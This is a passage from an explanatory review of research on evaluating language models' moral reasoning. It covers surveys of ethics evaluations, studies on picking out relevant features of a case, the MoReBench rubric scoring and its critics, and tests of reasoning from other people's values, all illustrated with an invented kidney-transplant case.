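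Another obstacle is that many considerations can bear on a case, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The team therefore wants tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details of the same question. Adversarial questions are designed to expose failures, but these variations can also provide evidence of competence. If a model chose kidney patient A because A would gain more years, raising B's expected survival from 12 years to 40 should change its verdict, but moving the operation to a Tuesday shouldn't.

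The last obstacle is moral pluralism. Values differ between cultures and areas of life, and better-designed questions can't remove that difference. The team suggests an international effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures.

### What most evaluations ask

Few researchers have run tests of this kind. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' ethical abilities.

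| What the researchers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the stated reasons were the basis of the verdict | 0 |

Almost all the papers used ready-made scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features. The case of the two kidney patients likewise gives only their ages, drinking, waiting time and prospects. A real hospital file would also include their hobbies, old prescriptions and arguments with staff, and a model would have to notice which details mattered. Snoswell and colleagues found only one possible exception, a 2021 evaluation that gave models a raw stream of information.

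They also doubt that reference answers are the right standard, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Their search ended in July 2025, so the survey doesn't cover later attempts to grade reasoning.

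### Picking out what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, judging how important each one is, explaining why it matters, combining these reasons into an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help. Six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published dilemmas. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and said which was better on each ability.

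The researchers converted these comparisons into a score, β, for each model, with the public's answers fixed at 0. The probability that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the public's is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which gives a probability of 58%.

No model did significantly worse than the public on any ability. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new cases, in which they surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details and removed morally loaded language. The table shows how often assessors would prefer each model's list of relevant features to the public's.

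| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made cases make models look more competent than they are, because picking out the relevant features is a large part of judging a case. The results support this, but the second experiment changed more than the irrelevant details. It also used different cases, different members of the public and different assessors, who mostly lived in Britain instead of North America.

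The human standard was also high, because the researchers used the best of several human answers for each case but the first answer from each model. In the second experiment, assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no better than the public's on any ability. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, but if they do and the assessors missed it, the ratings of the models are doubtful too. The models are also old, and adding irrelevant details to the MORPH-1K cases hardly changed the features that newer models listed.

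### Turning reasons into a score

Asking hundreds of people to compare answers is slow. *MoReBench* (2025) instead uses rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain or avoid. In a post of the same name introducing it, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) say the aim is to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance.

Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). In a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition, for example, stating a clear conclusion has a weight of +3, and recommending that the team leave a sick climber behind has −3.

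A model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies "yes" or "no". The score is then:

Score = 100 × (weights of good features present + sizes of the weights of bad features avoided) ÷ (sizes of all the weights)

An invented rubric for the two kidney patients shows how this works. It grades two answers that both choose A.

**Answer 1:** A should get the kidney. It would give A about 23 more years and B about 12. B will die within weeks without it. A could live for two years on dialysis, but another kidney may not arrive in that time. A would then die at 37, after a much shorter life than B has already had, and that matters more than B's urgency.

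**Answer 2:** A should get the kidney. A joined the list first, and it's only fair to respect the queue. B is 60, so the transplant would probably fail anyway.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that A would gain more years | +3 | Yes | No |
| Says that B would die within weeks without the kidney | +3 | Yes | No |
| Considers whether A could wait for another kidney | +2 | Yes | No |
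| Explains why its main reason outweighs the best reason for the other patient | +3 | Yes | No |
| Says whether A's drinking should count, and why | +2 | No | No |
| Makes a clear recommendation | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Treats a patient's life as worth less because of their job | −3 | No | No |
| Contradicts the medical facts in the case | −2 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **90** | **25** |

The weights add up to 20, ignoring minus signs. Answer 1 earns 13 points for what it contains and five for avoiding both mistakes, so it scores 90%. Answer 2 earns two points for its recommendation and three for not mentioning anyone's job, so it scores 25%. A test that graded only the verdict would give both answers the same score. An equally careful argument for patient B could also score 90%, because the rubric doesn't favour either patient.

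An empty response would also score 25, because it makes neither mistake. In *MoReBench*, negative criteria make up only about a tenth of the total weight, so an empty response would score roughly 10.

### What the models scored

The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. The models' final answers scored 72.3 on average, while their written reasoning, or traces, scored 55.0. The traces did best on the criteria for avoiding illegal or harmful advice, satisfying 81.1% of them on average. They did worst on the criteria for logical process, which cover how considerations interact and which should take priority, satisfying 47.9%. A model can therefore do well on what a compliance test checks and still be weak at weighing one person's claim against another's.

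In one dilemma about a scarce resource, an AI system that distributes medical supplies can either give away COVID tests, which would help poor communities now, or charge a small price for them and use the money to develop better tests. Claude Opus 4.1's trace listed the main considerations but included no next step, so it failed a criterion that required one. A Qwen model's trace passed because it included a proposal to give free tests to the poorest people and charge everyone else a small amount.

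It is hard to compare models by these scores because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. Qwen3-235B's final answers scored highest, at 77.6, and averaged about 6,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4's scored lowest, at 63.4, but were about a third as long. The researchers also calculated a score per 1,000 characters, which put Claude Sonnet 4 first with 30.6 and gave Qwen3-235B 12.9. Neither ranking is obviously right, because the first rewards padding and the second penalises a model for any sentence that earns points more slowly than the rest.

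The low trace scores are also hard to interpret because developers of closed models usually release only a summary of the trace, which may leave out considerations in the full text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored 36.1, while its final answers scored 74.3.

### Whether the rubrics underrated the models

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the scores understate what models can do, because an ordinary answer follows one line of argument and may leave out considerations the model could have named. Lazar also worked on both *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*. Zhu and Lazar had models write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had done. GPT-oss-120b then checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric covered, using 100 cases.

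| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The frontier models can clearly produce most of the considerations the philosophers listed. But the four small models did almost as well, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the small models' ordinary answers were much worse. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. It could also mean that high coverage is easy to get, because a long list of stock considerations such as safety, fairness and trust will match many criteria in almost any rubric. A researcher could test this by scoring a generic list that a model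 wrote without seeing the case.

Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some readers won't count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration. On consequences, harms and benefits, the human rubrics had slightly more unique points than the models' (917 against 878).

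They also argue that many of the human criteria were too specific. Under the experts' instructions, a criterion should apply to most good answers, not just to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria seem too demanding. In the Himalayan case, an answer earns two points for conceding that pressing on might better respect the wishes of the sick climber's friend, which a good answer could reasonably omit. But more general criteria are easier for a vague answer to meet. Under the new rubrics, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. The two models that revised the criteria were also among those being scored, although their scores rose by about as much as the other models' did.

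Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, nobody can say whether a score of 60 is good or bad. *MoReBench* contains a rough comparison. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one conclusion, its researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite sides of 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics seemed even-handed. If those scores are on the same scale as the models', the experts scored lower than the average model's final answer, which scored 72.3. The experts' essays were only about 500 words long, which probably lowered their scores, but the result supports the view that a score in the 70s doesn't indicate poor reasoning.

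### Listing considerations and weighing them

Writing a good rubric shows that a model can identify the relevant considerations, but a transplant committee also needs to know how the model weighs them against each other. Zhu and Lazar think the higher scores after rewriting show that models can weigh considerations too. They acknowledge that the method can't check whether an argument is logically valid or whether the recommendation follows from it.

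The invented rubric's criterion about one reason outweighing another shows the difficulty. Answer 1 earns three points for saying that A's shorter life matters more than B's urgency. It would earn the same three points for saying that B's urgency matters more, or for giving a weak explanation, because the grader only checks whether an explanation is there.

Weighing is easier to detect across several versions of a case. A researcher could raise the number of years B would gain from 12 to 40 in small steps. A model that weighs years gained against other claims should switch from A to B at some point and not switch back. Libert and colleagues' test with rising prices worked in the same way. Such a test checks whether the model's weights stay the same as the numbers change, so researchers don't have to agree on the correct weights.

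### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

A rubric grades text, and the text may not describe how the model reached its verdict. *MoReBench* cites research in which models' written reasoning failed to reflect their internal processing, and the same doubt applies to the reasons models gave for choosing lotteries in the kidney study. *MoReBench* still treats reasoning traces as informative, because a hard problem may require a model to work through intermediate steps in writing. In its results, however, models with better traces did not reliably write better final answers. The correlation across the 14 models was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither was statistically significant.

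The Qwen trace about COVID tests illustrates the imitation problem. It includes a suggestion that the user may be testing whether the AI prefers compassion or pragmatism, and the line "I must model human ethical reasoning." The detailed discussion of fairness to the poor that follows would earn credit, but a grader using the rubric can't tell whether fairness led to the recommendation or whether the model was writing what a thoughtful person would be expected to say.

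Changing the facts that an answer cites would give better evidence of whether the model relied on its stated reason. Answer 1 chooses A because A would otherwise have a much shorter life than B. If both patients were 60, that reason would disappear. A model that still chose A but gave a new reason probably hadn't relied on the first one.

### The graders and the people who write the rubrics

AI graders make mistakes, and even random mistakes shrink the differences between scores. Suppose a grader misjudges 20% of criteria at random. An answer that satisfies 90% of an equally weighted rubric would score 74 on average (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20), and one that satisfies 60% would score 56. The true gap of 30 points would shrink to 18.

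GPT-oss-120b's replies matched an expert's with a macro-F1 of 77.2 out of 100. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, counting "yes" and "no" equally. Two experts matched each other at 74.9, so replacing the model with one expert wouldn't have made the grading more consistent. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a grader that gives too much credit for fluent or familiar phrasing will favour some models over others. Zhu and Lazar's figures show no sign that GPT-oss-120b favoured its own answers, which it scored at 70.2 under the original rubrics, close to the average of 70.9 for the other models.

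For a test meant to apply across cultures, the choice of criteria matters more than the choice of grader. About 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and none came from Africa. They were told to avoid relying on any one moral theory, and reviewers were told to remove claims that many moral philosophers dispute. These instructions protect against one philosopher's preferred theory, but not against assumptions that most of the philosophers share.

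Such a rubric could miss the reasoning behind the district clinic's elders-first rule. An expert there might add a criterion worth +3 for considering what younger people owe their elders. Answer 1 doesn't mention this, so the new criterion would lower its score from 90 to 78. Snoswell and colleagues found that nearly all the moral frameworks in the evaluations they surveyed were Western, with rare exceptions such as one study based on ancient Sanskrit tales.

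In a companion test, MoReBench-Theory, models must reason within a named moral theory. On average, they scored 65.9 for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but 58.0 for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7 for a theory based on bargaining between self-interested people. All five theories come from Western philosophy, so the test doesn't measure how well a model would reason about, say, Confucian duties to parents.

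### Judging a case from someone else's values

Another way to test for pluralism is to give a model a person's values and ask what that person would conclude. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. Each dilemma has 11 descriptions of a character with particular values, for a total of 3,795. Models had to say whether the character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Three people who hadn't worked on the character descriptions checked the expected answers.

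| How the character sees the case now | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Mistral-123B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both sides but leans one way | 93% | 94% | 85% |
| Is torn equally between them | 38% | 49% | 63% |
| Used to favour one side but is now torn | 56% | 44% | 65% |
| Had a challenging experience but kept the same view | 67% | 77% | 60% |

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The models were good at following a character who leaned one way, but much worse at following one who was torn. Suppose a member of a transplant committee gives equal weight to B's urgency and A's extra years. This person is undecided, but GPT-4o would often have assigned them a firm view. If the committee had used it to summarise members' opinions, the summary could have shown a majority that didn't exist.

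Lee and colleagues also conclude that models struggle when a character's values change. Part of that difficulty is the same trouble with indecision, because the right answer for a character who is now torn is "ambiguous". Indecision doesn't explain all of it, because the models also made many mistakes about characters who kept their original view after a challenging experience, where the right answer was "yes" or "no".

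The stronger a model's preference between two values, the harder it was to steer towards the other (a correlation of −0.33). The relationship was clear for the Qwen and Llama models but not statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral. Asking a model what a character would think usually worked better than telling it to answer as that character. A clinic that wants a model to apply an elders-first rule should therefore first find out whom the model favours when given no rule, then try both wordings.
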